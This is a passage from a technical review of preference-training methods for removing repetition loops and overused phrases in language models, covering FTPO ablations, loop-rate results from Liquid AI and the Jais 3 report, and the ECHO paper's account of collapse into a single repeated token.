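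An early checkpoint of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B fell into loops in 10.2% of its answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts before training and 1.4% afterwards. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, the rate fell from 22.9% to 1% when the software always picked the most likely token. Collecting 20,000 training pairs for the LFM model took about an hour on eight accelerator chips, and the training took one to two hours on a single chip.

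Benchmark scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes the LFM model's gains entirely to the reduction in looping, because the training data contain nothing new about mathematics or code. The untrained checkpoint's scores partly support this, since they were lower at the temperatures where it looped more often. But more than a fifth of Qwen's answers had been looping, and fixing even some of them would raise its average even if training had slightly weakened its reasoning elsewhere. Comparing scores on questions where the model looped neither before nor after training would be a better test for such damage.

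Removing the loops also changed which temperature worked best. After Antidoom, both models scored best at low temperatures and worse near 1. Developers have often preferred higher temperatures for reasoning models, believing they help a model explore more solutions, but Liquid AI concludes that higher temperatures had mainly helped by breaking loops.

Liquid AI usually had to stop training at a preference accuracy of 35% to avoid damaging the model, whereas gemma-3-12b tolerated nearly 100%. This may be partly because fiction can be written without "Elara", while almost every answer from a reasoning model requires "So" and "the". Stopping early still removed most loops, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a token can become much less likely before any alternative overtakes it.

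After one round of training, other tokens sometimes began to trigger loops. Liquid AI found that repeating the whole procedure on the trained model reduced looping further. The shift to other tokens resembles the displacement of character names, except that here the developers measured all loops, including those that began with new tokens.

The DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") sampler can also stop loops without any training, by blocking sequences that have already appeared several times in the same text. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) studies this approach to verbatim loops. The sampler cannot reduce the overuse of a phrase across texts, because a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand stories never repeats within any of them.

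### Results from other developers

Paech also wrote Liquid AI's report, so it is not an independent replication. In November 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi published separate evidence in *Jais 3* (2026), its report on a family of Arabic-centred models developed with two companies. The report describes an FTPO stage for six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The training used Liquid AI's loop detector and prompts, a margin of 2, and the default tether strengths of 0.4 and 0.05.

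The developers tested each model on 3,061 prompts that had played no part in the FTPO training, at three low temperatures. The percentages of answers that looped were:

| Model size (parameters) | Before FTPO | After FTPO | After later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
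| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The average rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2% after FTPO, and every model improved by far more than the statistical uncertainty of about one percentage point. These results are solid because they are based on 9,183 answers per model at each stage. They also show that FTPO can work on a model far larger than Llama-3.3-70B without restricting training to the output head. However, the developers did freeze the routed experts, which are specialised components, in the two largest mixture-of-experts models. Models of this type activate only some of their parameters for each token.

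Before FTPO, the models looped most at low temperatures, when sampling is least random, so this test was a demanding one for them. After FTPO, every model's loop rate instead rose slightly with temperature, so the higher settings recommended to users would not necessarily reduce looping. The detector also recognises only verbatim repetition, with a repeating unit of up to 1,024 characters, so it would miss a model that repeated itself in different words. FTPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points, a modest gain that suggests the improvement was useful in practice.

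As in Liquid AI's work, training stopped when preference accuracy reached 0.35. The tether penalties grew steadily until that point in every run. The models were therefore still drifting from their references when training ended, so both the tethers and the early stop limited the drift.

The institute had already used FTPO on two earlier models, with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a short FTPO stage removed almost all runaway answers and barely changed standard benchmark scores. Performance improved most on agent tasks, because a single endless answer can stall a whole task. The report gives no loop rates, so it is less informative than the results for the Jais models.

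Neither report compares FTPO with DPO or includes a run without the tethers. They support the claim that the complete recipe reduces loops, including when used by developers who did not invent it. The evidence that FTPO suppresses overused phrases with less damage than DPO still comes only from Paech and colleagues' work on gemma-3-12b.

The two reports together also suggest that further training can weaken the repair. The Jais models of 3.7 and 7 billion parameters started from the finished K2-Horizon models of the same sizes, which had already been through FTPO. After further pretraining on Arabic and English text, they looped in 10.3% and 9.4% of answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 15.9% and 14.1%. By contrast, reinforcement learning after the second FTPO stage reduced looping further. A developer who plans more training on new text would probably do better to run FTPO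 afterwards.

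## What happened when the margin clip and the tether were weakened?

Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with FTPO at its default settings, then three more times, changing one setting each time. When they raised the margin from 2 to 16, which effectively disabled the clip, the model repeated a single word. Removing the tether on the target logits cut the writing score by about two-fifths. Making that tether eight times as strong preserved the writing but left 44% of the banned patterns in place. The clip and the tether both mattered in this setup, but the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

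### The four training runs

Each run had 10,000 training examples and stopped early if preference accuracy reached 95%. The tether on the non-target logits stayed at its default strength of 0.4 throughout. The last three columns of the table give the average change in the logits of the chosen, rejected and other tokens.

| Run | Margin | Target tether | Writing | Suppression | Data used | Chosen | Rejected | Others |
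|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | n/a | 67.8 | 0% | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Strong target tether | 2 | 0.4 | 69.7 | 55.9% | 100% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |
| Default | 2 | 0.05 | 67.9 | 84.5% | 66% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| No target tether | 2 | 0 | 39.7 | 94.5% | 46% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Clip disabled | 16 | 0.05 | 19.6 | 98.2% | 37% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |

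With the clip disabled and both tethers at their default strengths, the model scored even lower than the 28 that gemma-3-12b scored under token banning with 8,000 patterns, so the tethers alone were not enough to prevent collapse. The clip wasn't enough either, because the model without a target tether lost 28 points with the clip at its usual setting.

Paech and colleagues report only one run per setting, so we can't directly measure how much the scores vary by chance. Falls of 28 and 48 points are still unlikely to be chance, since FTPO runs with three different ban lists all scored between 67.3 and 68.9. But the strong tether's gain of about 2 points over the untrained model could easily be chance.

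With the strong tether, preference accuracy reached only 74% by the end of the data, but the model stopped producing more than half of the banned patterns, with no measured loss of quality. This setting might suit a developer who wants fewer clichés but must avoid damaging the model.

The suppression rates of the two damaged models are misleading, because a model that repeats one word will produce almost no banned phrases whether or not it has learned to avoid them. If only about 11% of the output from the model with the clip disabled were readable, and the model suppressed banned patterns in that text by the same 84.5% as the default model, its overall rate would reach 98.2%. Counting banned patterns only in the readable stories would give a fairer comparison.

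The average writing score also doesn't show whether the model degraded or sometimes collapsed. A score of 39.7 could come from stories that were all rather bad, or from a mixture of normal stories and ruined ones.

### An error in the reported loss of quality

In the October 2025 version of the paper, the text gives a 71% loss of quality for removing the target tether. The table in the same appendix gives a different result:

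$$\frac{67.80-39.65}{67.80}\approx 42\%,\qquad \frac{67.80-19.57}{67.80}\approx 71\%$$

The first figure is for the run without the target tether, and the second is for the run with the clip disabled. The text probably attaches the right percentage to the wrong run. The table is more believable than the text, because a score of 19.6 is much more plausible than 39.7 for a model that repeats one word.

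The mistake makes the target tether look more important than it was. In the corrected figures, disabling the clip did considerably more damage than removing the tether. Paech and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and its abstract does not mention this experiment.

### How far the rejected tokens fell

The rejected logits fell furthest in the run without a target tether, by 8.31 on average, yet the model with the clip disabled wrote worse. Part of the explanation is that the other logits also fell by 3.17 without the target tether. Since only the differences between logits matter, a better measure is how far the rejected logit fell relative to the others:

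| Run | Fall in rejected logit, relative to others | Rise in chosen logits, relative to others | Growth in logit gap | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong target tether | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 69.7 |
| Default | 3.7 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 67.9 |
| No target tether | 5.1 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 39.7 |
| Clip disabled | 6.7 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 19.6 |

The order now matches the order of the writing scores. This is suggestive, but there are only four runs, and ranking them by growth in the logit gap gives the same order.

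The damage also wasn't proportional to the fall. Between the strong-tether run and the default run, the relative fall grew by 2.1 logits and the writing score dropped by less than 2 points. Between the default run and the run without a target tether, the fall grew by only 1.5 logits, but the score dropped by 28 points. Perhaps gemma-3-12b can tolerate a fall of about 4 logits but not 5. Or some other change may have caused both the fall and the damage.

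The growth in the gap points towards the second explanation. The gap grew by 5.2 logits with the target tether and 5.4 without it, but the two models' outputs were very different. At the default setting, the chosen tokens rose by 1.5 logits relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Without the target tether they rose by only 0.3, and nearly all of the widening came from the rejected token's fall.

An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose the rejected token starts with 90% of the probability, the chosen tokens share 5% and all other tokens share 5%. Applying each run's average changes gives:

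| Run | Rejected | Chosen | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Strong target tether | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| Default | 8% | 75% | 17% |
| No target tether | 4% | 54% | 42% |
| Clip disabled | 0.3% | 86% | 14% |

Without the target tether, 42% of the probability goes to tokens outside the chosen set. Some of them would be good continuations that the training example didn't list, but others would make no sense there. A model that often picked the nonsensical ones would write worse, which fits the lower score.

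The last row is more puzzling because the model with the clip disabled is the one that repeated a single word, yet its averages look better than the default model's. On average, it put more probability on the chosen tokens and less on the others.

One reason is that a single runaway token would barely change an average over the whole vocabulary. Another is that chosen and rejected tokens exist only where a banned phrase would begin, so averages over them leave out the rest of a story, including the places where the model had already started to repeat itself. Finding the collapse would require recording which token became most likely in ordinary text, and by how much.

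### How hard the tether was pulling

Paech's documentation lists a scale of 0.1 for the preference term, but the published formula doesn't include it. The strong-tether run helps settle whether the software applies this scale, because with a strong tether the results should be very different with and without it.

Consider an example with four chosen tokens, all still well behind the rejected one. According to the published formula, the preference term pushes the rejected logit down with a strength of nearly 1. After a fall of 1.5, the strong tether pulls it back with a strength of

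$$0.4\times\frac{2\,(1.5-0.5)}{5}=0.16$$

A pull of 0.16 could hold a logit against a push of 0.1, which the scale would give, but hardly against a push of 1. In the run, the rejected logits had fallen by only 1.5 after all 10,000 examples, so the software probably did apply the scale. The calculation is rough because the number of chosen tokens varies and the logits don't move independently.

If the scale was in force, the default tether's pull in the run with the clip disabled would have been about 0.13 after the average fall of 7.02, slightly more than the push of 0.1. That would have been enough, on average, to stop the rejected logits from falling further, but the tether allowed too much movement before it balanced the loss, and the model had already collapsed by then.

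A stronger tether might have prevented this. With the scale of 0.1, the push from the preference term can't exceed 0.1 however large the margin is. A target tether of 0.4 should therefore stop the rejected logits at about the same place with a margin of 16 as with a margin of 2. Running that combination would directly test whether a tether can replace the clip, although the model would probably also suppress fewer banned phrases. Paech and colleagues changed the two settings only separately. They also did not disable the clip and remove the target tether in the same run, so their results don't show whether losing both is worse than losing either.

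### The fall in all the other logits

The run without a target tether has another odd feature. Its non-target logits fell by 3.17 on average, even though the tether on those logits was still at full strength. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the penalty for this movement must have been at least

$$0.4\times 3.17^2\approx 4.0$$

For chosen tokens that start 4 logits behind, the preference loss is about 6 under the published formula, or 0.6 with the scale of 0.1. With the 0.1 scale, the model would have finished training with a much higher total loss than it started with, which should not happen if training was steadily reducing the loss.

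The run may have become unstable, with updates that overshot and had no time to recover before the early stop. The averages may also come from different examples than those the tether acted on. Either way, the whole vocabulary moved without the target tether, so it would be too simple to conclude that the tether protects only the chosen and rejected tokens.

A uniform fall of 3.17 would be harmless in itself. But the average doesn't show how uniform the fall was, and even small differences in how far tokens fell matter when those tokens are almost equally likely to come next.

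### Two changes in one margin

Paech and colleagues call the run with a margin of 16 "no margin clipping", but the larger margin also increased the gap at which the loss stops pushing. The next table separates the two changes. It shows how strongly the loss pushes on the rejected logit, before any overall scaling, assuming that all the chosen tokens have the same gap.

| Gap requested by the loss | Switch-off | Push at gap 0 | Push at gap 1 | Push at gap 3 | Push at gap 7 |
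|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at 2 (default) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | none | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 16 | at 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | at 16 (the run with the clip disabled) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Paech and colleagues tested the first and last rows. The second row is closer to what most readers would understand by "no clipping", because it removes only the switch-off from the loss. With that change, the push would still fade quickly by itself, and the damage would probably be much smaller.

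DPO with $\beta=1$ gives some support to this guess. Its push fades along the same curve but never switches off, and it did very little damage to gemma-3-12b's writing. The comparison is loose because the two methods differ in other ways, but it suggests that training toward a gap of 16 did more harm than removing the switch-off at 2.

Both runs stopped at the same preference accuracy, but the run with a margin of 16 widened the average gap by 3.3 logits more than the default run. If a typical gap started at −4, it would have ended at about 1.2 in the default run and 4.5 with the larger margin. In the default run, the typical pair had not yet reached the clip. With a margin of 16, training kept widening the gap at full strength even for the pairs that were easiest to separate, while the model was still learning the harder ones.

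### Speed and the stopping point

The damaged models were trained on fewer examples than the default model, so too many training examples can't explain the damage. The default model used about 6,600 examples, compared with 4,600 for the model without a target tether and 3,700 for the one with the clip disabled. The average gap grew faster in the damaged models, by 1.2 logits per thousand examples without the target tether and 2.3 with the clip disabled, compared with 0.8 at the default settings.

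Faster training can itself damage the model. Paech and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to account for this when they compared FTPO with DPO at increasing levels of accuracy, but in this experiment they left the other settings at their defaults. A lower learning rate might have made the weakened versions safer, though it would not have changed the gap that the loss trained the model to reach.

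The 95% stopping point was also unusually late. Paech recommends stopping at 80–90%, or earlier for models that degrade easily, and Liquid AI stopped at 35%. Early stopping is itself a safeguard, so the experiment tested the other safeguards with this one already loosened. The model without a target tether would have drifted less if training had stopped at 85%, and it might have kept more of its writing quality. The default model reached 95% without losing writing quality, so the full set of safeguards at least makes the timing of the stop less critical.

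Paech and colleagues also never weakened the non-target tether, which is supposed to protect most of the vocabulary. Quazim0t0 did vary it, but only in a tiny model trained to stop repetition loops. For gemma-3-12b, the experiment supports only the claim that the target tether prevented serious damage when training continued to 95% accuracy. Other models may need a different balance of restraints, as Llama-3.3-70B did.

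## What happens inside a model that collapses, and does a reference model stop it?

*ECHO*, by researchers at the University of Tokyo, TIER IV and Huawei, traces one kind of collapse to a shift that preference training adds to a model's hidden states at every position. The shift raises the logit of one token until the model writes little else. Adding a reference model to the loss did not prevent the collapse. However, the models were trained on whole answers and without a squared-error tether like FTPO's, so the results cast doubt on only one way of using a reference model.

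### Good rankings and ruined text

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of driving decisions. Each list held four responses, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. The loss scored a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability of its $t$-th token given everything before it. Training pushed each response's score above the scores of those ranked below it. For two responses, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta[s(y_c)-s(y_r)])$. Unlike DPO, this method averages over the tokens instead of summing over them, and it has no reference model.

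After three passes through the data, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the texts it generated degenerated, nearly all into repetitions of "textt", a token that the untrained model had ranked far down its vocabulary. Within the rejected responses, training took probability away from the tokens the untrained model expected, and 89% of that probability went to "textt". *ECHO* calls such a token a vocabulary well.

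A well differs from the squeezing effect, which moves probability to tokens that the model already favours. The well tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the model's preferred token. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithms are natural ones. For two tokens that could follow the same text, a difference of one nat is a difference of one logit.)

Two more runs with different random seeds collapsed onto the same token, and so did a run that updated all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Before that last run, the researchers predicted in writing that it would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it did so by step 250. They also tried 16 other base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Of the 17 models, 14 collapsed within six times the original amount of training. Twelve of those formed a single-token well, and the other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, cycled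 through forms of "collision" and "crash".

Of the three models that did not collapse, only Llama-3.2-3B clearly resisted it. The researchers trained the other two for only half the limit set for the rest of the models, and one of these two, Phi-3-mini, already repeated "speed" in 39% of its samples.

The collapse also occurred on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset broader than the driving lists, where Llama-2-7B ended up repeating "Conf".

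### The common-mode offset

To find the cause, the researchers compared the final hidden states of the trained and untrained models on the same text. At each position $t$ they split the change into two parts:

$$h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}=\bar b+r_t$$

The first part, the common-mode offset $\bar b$, is the average change over all positions in a set of rejected responses. The residual $r_t$ is the part of the change specific to position $t$.

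The offsets of individual responses were nearly parallel, so their average is meaningful. Across prompts, the median cosine between a single response's offset and the overall average was above 0.97 (1 means the same direction). Training also moved the hidden states for chosen and rejected responses in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.996 between their offsets.

The offset raises the logit of token $j$ by $w_j\cdot\bar b$, where $w_j$ is that token's output vector. In the runs that formed a single-token well, the token with the largest increase became the well. Tokens with unusually long output vectors get the largest increases from a given shift, which helps explain why obscure fragments like "textt" so often become the well, although an ordinary token like "Conf" can too.

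### Why the loss hardly reacts to the offset

A ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so lowering every score equally leaves the loss unchanged. To measure how close the offset comes to doing this, the researchers added it to the untrained model's hidden states and rescored 200 unseen lists. The table gives average changes in nats per token for four collapsed runs. The last column averages the absolute change in the difference.

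| Model and data | Chosen score | Rejected scores | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |

For a small shift, the algebra shows which part of it the loss can detect. The score of a response changes by approximately

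$$g_y\cdot\bar b,\qquad g_y=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\Big(w_{y_t}-\sum_j p_{t,j}\,w_j\Big)$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. With two responses, the loss reacts only to $(g_c-g_r)\cdot\bar b$, a single direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. The trained offsets lay almost entirely outside it, with a cosine of at most 0.16.

This explains why nothing limits the offset, but not why it grows. It probably grows because raising the probability of an irrelevant token is an easy way to make every token of a rejected response less probable. This also makes the chosen response less probable, but the residual can partly reverse that. On the driving lists, the offset alone would have lowered the chosen score by 65 nats per token, but training as a whole lowered it by 21.

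### Isolating, hiding, injecting and removing the offset

A shift that accompanies collapse need not cause it, so the researchers tested its effect with four interventions. In the first, they added either the offset $\bar b$ or the residual $r_t$ alone to the untrained model's hidden states. Adding the offset made the well the most likely token at nearly every position in the rejected responses, more often than in the trained model. Adding the residual rarely did this.

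The second test, called centring, subtracted the offset from the hidden states before computing the loss on rejected responses. After that change, pointing the offset at a junk token no longer lowered those responses' scores. On the driving lists, Llama-2-7B still developed a large offset, but it pointed away from the vocabulary's output vectors, and a well did not form.

In the third test, the researchers injected a trained offset into an untrained model, which then produced the well token on every test prompt. Random offsets of the same length did not have this effect. When the researchers removed only the offset's component along the well token's output vector, the model collapsed onto a different token.

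Finally, they took the collapsed Llama-2-7B and subtracted the offset's effect on the logits as it generated text for 60 prompts:

| Subtracted from the logits | Degenerate texts | Chosen responses, log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −13.4 |
| The increase for "textt" only | 22% | −8.7 |
| The eight largest increases | 65% | −7.2 |
| Half of the whole offset | 0% | −4.7 |
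| The whole offset | 7% | −5.3 |

Together these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes this collapse. The last test also shows that blocking the runaway token does not fully fix the collapse, because the next-ranked token replaces it. Removing the offset restored normal text, but the model had never learned the answer format it was supposed to use.

Another possible explanation is that the logits had grown too large overall. Penalizing their scale reduced it 2.5-fold, but the well still received 65–66% of the displaced probability, compared with 74% without the penalty.

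### When a shift becomes a well

Supervised fine-tuning on good answers, without a ranking loss, also gave Llama-2-7B an offset shared by chosen and rejected responses. This offset was about 60% as long as the one in the collapsed driving run, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, and no well formed. A shared offset is therefore a normal result of fine-tuning, and its danger depends on its direction and length.

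*ECHO* measures the danger with a ratio called the dose. This is how much the offset raises the well token relative to the untrained model's top-ranked token, divided by that token's original lead over the well token. If the lead was 20 nats, an offset that closes 10 of them has a dose of 0.5. The well token takes over only once the dose passes 1.

This is true almost by definition when the offset acts alone, but it also held during real training. In 510 snapshots, the well never led at more than half of positions while the median dose was below 1. But a dose above 1 was not always enough. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75 for the token "e", which still led at only 29% of positions, so the residual must have counteracted much of the offset.

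### Adding a reference model

The researchers then compared three losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The first was the per-token loss above with a reference model added, so that each score became the average log-ratio between the trained and reference models. The second was SimPO, which also averages over tokens but has no reference model and requires the chosen response's score to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. The third was ordinary DPO.

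Here, a loss's demand is the gap per token at which its gradient has fallen to about 1% of its size at a gap of zero. For the per-token loss, this is $5/\beta$. The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which a public reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the untrained model's. All these runs started with Llama-2-7B.

| Loss | Training length | Demand (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate texts | Win rate |
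|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| The same with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

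Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference. The offset was nearly as long, and the model collapsed just as thoroughly. The same happened on the driving lists. DPO, which also uses a reference model, did not collapse even after three times as much training.

*ECHO* attributes DPO's stability to its low demand. DPO sums log-probabilities over a whole response, and the responses averaged 182 tokens, so a modest advantage on each token produces a large total. The push therefore fades once the gap reaches about $5/(0.1\times182)\approx0.3$ nats per token. The per-token loss had a demand of 42, so it kept pushing far beyond the 17.5 nats by which the untrained model's first choice typically led the eventual well.

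Demand is a useful predictor, but other runs show it can't be the whole explanation. SimPO's demand of 2.4 is far below 17.5, yet the dose still passed 1 after long enough training. DPO was trained with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, which gives a demand of about 92 by the same formula, but in that set of runs only losses that averaged over tokens pushed the dose past 1. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them seems to offer some protection beyond lowering the demand.

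SimPO's first row shows that a count of repetitive or nearly empty texts can miss damage to a model. Only 0.7% of its texts fell into those categories, but the reward model scored the untrained model's answers higher on more than nine in ten prompts because the texts had turned into strings of unrelated words. Starting from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning helped at first, with a win rate of 63% against that starting model. With three times the training, the rate fell to 34%.

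### What the reference changes in a preference loss

The reference model failed because, as in single-token DPO, it only adds a constant to each pair, so it does not oppose an offset that lowers both scores together. The constant does affect when DPO's push fades, so the push can weaken while the model still prefers the rejected answer. To prevent this, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, treat the reference gap as zero whenever the reference model prefers the rejected answer, as it nearly always does in token suppression. They keep the usual gap for other pairs because they think it stabilises training. For suppression, their change would strengthen the push on almost every example, so it would probably remove more of the unwanted phrases but also cause more drift.

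A frozen reference does not limit the gap either. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared DPO with IPO, a loss that uses the same kind of reference but penalises the squared distance between the gap's growth and a fixed target. After 2,000 steps, DPO's gap had reached 1,540 nats for whole answers, while IPO's stayed near 5, its predicted value. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list "frozen ref constrains drift" among their confirmed predictions, citing an 82-fold difference. The reference may restrain drift in some comparisons, but IPO's finite target bounded the gap here. IPO still scored slightly below DPO on an instruction-following test for all three models they tried.

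According to the theoretical analysis in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), DPO enforces its implicit KL penalty only on the distribution of its training data. It therefore can't guarantee a bounded divergence from the reference model when that model covers the possible answers poorly.

### What prevented the well

Several published remedies try to stop chosen answers from becoming less likely. The simplest adds a likelihood term, which trains the model to predict the chosen response as in supervised fine-tuning. On the driving lists, with three times the usual training, this remedy left 71% of the displaced probability in a single well. N-DPO and DPO-Positive, which regulate log-probabilities, left 78% and 81%.

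The likelihood term helped more than the first figure suggests, because only 2% of the generated texts degenerated. In such runs the well tends to move to positions after the end of the answer, where the likelihood term has no effect, so a user who stopped reading at the end of the answer would see nothing wrong.

For the driving lists, the researchers kept the likelihood term and added centring and one or both of two penalties on the offset. The first penalises the offset's length. The second penalises the largest increase it gives to any token's logit, using a smooth approximation to the maximum. None of the four base models formed a well, even with at least as much training as had made each one collapse. No token received more than 20% of the displaced probability, and the one that received the most was an ordinary token such as a full stop. Ranking accuracy stayed at 94–96%.

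With six times the usual training, the problem partly returned in both OLMo models tested. The offset no longer lifted the surviving wells, but the residual did. Also penalising the residual fixed OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 began repeating families of related words instead.

Preventing a well also did not guarantee good answers, as the win rates for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback show:

| Training | Win rate |
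|---|---|
| Centring only | 20% |
| Centring and a penalty on the largest logit increase | 17% |
| Full recipe, weak likelihood term (0.1) | 52% |
| Full recipe, normal likelihood term (1.0) | 65% |
| Likelihood term only | 64% |
| DPO | 68% |

In these runs, the likelihood term accounts for nearly all the quality. Offset control is useful for losses that would otherwise form a well, but a developer who needs only pairwise preferences could use DPO at its usual setting and get slightly better answers.

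The two penalties also act as a kind of tether to the original model, because the offset they penalise is defined as the distance from that model's hidden states. In *ECHO*, a reference model helped when it was used to measure drift directly, but not when it only shifted the starting point of the loss. The paper therefore doesn't show that a reference model is useless against collapse.

### How far this applies to FTPO

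FTPO uses its reference in the second way. Its tethers would heavily penalise an offset that moved much of the vocabulary, but hardly penalise one that mainly raised a single token's logit. *ECHO* covers that case by penalising the largest logit increase, and FTPO has no equivalent penalty.

Training on single tokens also changes the incentive to form a well. In a long response, raising a junk token lowers the probability of the rejected text at every position. In a single-token pair, raising it doesn't lower the loss, because the softmax denominator cancels. A well could still form as a side effect, as when the bystander rose in the earlier three-token example.

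However, less restrains such a side effect with single-token pairs, because their loss is unaffected by any shift perpendicular to $w_c-w_r$, whereas with long responses such a shift still has a small second-order effect. But the direction of $w_c-w_r$ changes with the tokens, and Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, warn against assuming a common direction across examples on this basis alone. FTPO's examples cover hundreds of different phrases, so their shifts may partly cancel. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, report nearly parallel shifts after ordinary DPO, but their evidence is thin and comes from training on whole answers.

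Demand transfers more directly, and it changes how safe DPO looks. The usual setting of $\beta=0.1$ gives a low demand only because a long response spreads the gap over many tokens. For a response of one token, the demand is $5/0.1=50$ logits, higher than that of the per-token loss that collapsed. The experiments of Paech and colleagues on gemma-3-12b can be arranged by demand, which for DPO counts growth in the gap and for FTPO the gap itself:

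| Single-token training | Demand (logits) | Effect on writing score |
|---|---|---|
| FTPO, default | 2 | none measured |
| FTPO without the target tether | 2 | down 28 points |
| DPO, β = 1 | 5 | less than 1% lower |
| FTPO, margin of 16 | 16 | down 48 points, one word repeated |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 50 | down 5 to 13 points |

Within each method, raising the demand made the damage worse, as *ECHO* would predict. This pattern does not hold across methods, perhaps because the DPO runs in the last row stopped at a preference accuracy of 85%, while the FTPO runs aimed for 95%. The second row is the most informative about tethering because that run had the same low demand as the default. In FTPO, a low demand was not enough to prevent the damage, at least when training continues toward the 95% target.

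The results also help assess two of FTPO's other safeguards. Training only the output head, as Paech and colleagues did for Llama-3.3-70B, prevents an offset because the hidden states cannot change. Early stopping based on preference accuracy looks weaker. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs in *ECHO*, models that ranked unseen answers better tended to have lower win rates, with a correlation of −0.78. Much of this correlation may be due to which loss each run used, but the runs show that a model can have high preference accuracy and still produce ruined text.

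Nobody has reported whether the gemma-3-12b model that repeated one word had formed a vocabulary well. Checking would require only the trained and untrained models and some ordinary text. If training had shifted the hidden states by a common vector, and the repeated word was among the tokens that vector lifted most, the two collapses would probably share a mechanism. The same measurement could also be used during training to warn of collapse. In seven of the nine models that the researchers tracked closely, the eventual well was among the eight most-lifted tokens before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps before.

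## Can other safeguards replace a tether to reference logits?

Other methods limit the damage from preference training by capping the gap between chosen and rejected answers, keeping chosen answers likely, or softening the penalty on rejected tokens. Several beat DPO in published tests, including one that uses no reference model. But in those tests, models were trained on whole answers and FTPO was not included, so the methods' formulas are the best guide to how they would handle single tokens.

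### Losses that stop at a fixed gap

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces DPO's fading push with a target. For a single-token pair whose logit gap has grown by $u$ since training began, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(u-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The strength $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. At $\tau=0.1$, the target is for the gap to grow by 5 logits, and the loss narrows the gap if it overshoots. Values of $\tau$ are not always comparable between papers because some write the loss differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a version in which a strength of 0.1 sets a target of 10 logits.

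The argument for IPO is that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the KL term meant to restrain the model (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, 2025). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a toy experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not.

IPO has two weaknesses for suppression. First, its target is relative to the reference model, so, like DPO at $\beta=1$, it can leave the chosen token less likely than the rejected one if the chosen token started far behind. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes more generally that the target must be large enough to overcome the reference model's preference on every pair. Second, IPO limits only the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization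 with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes it for not keeping each answer's own probability near the reference.

*SLiC-HF* (2023) uses a hinge, which pushes with constant strength up to a margin $\delta$ and then stops:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}}=\max(0,\ \delta-\Delta)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^*)$$

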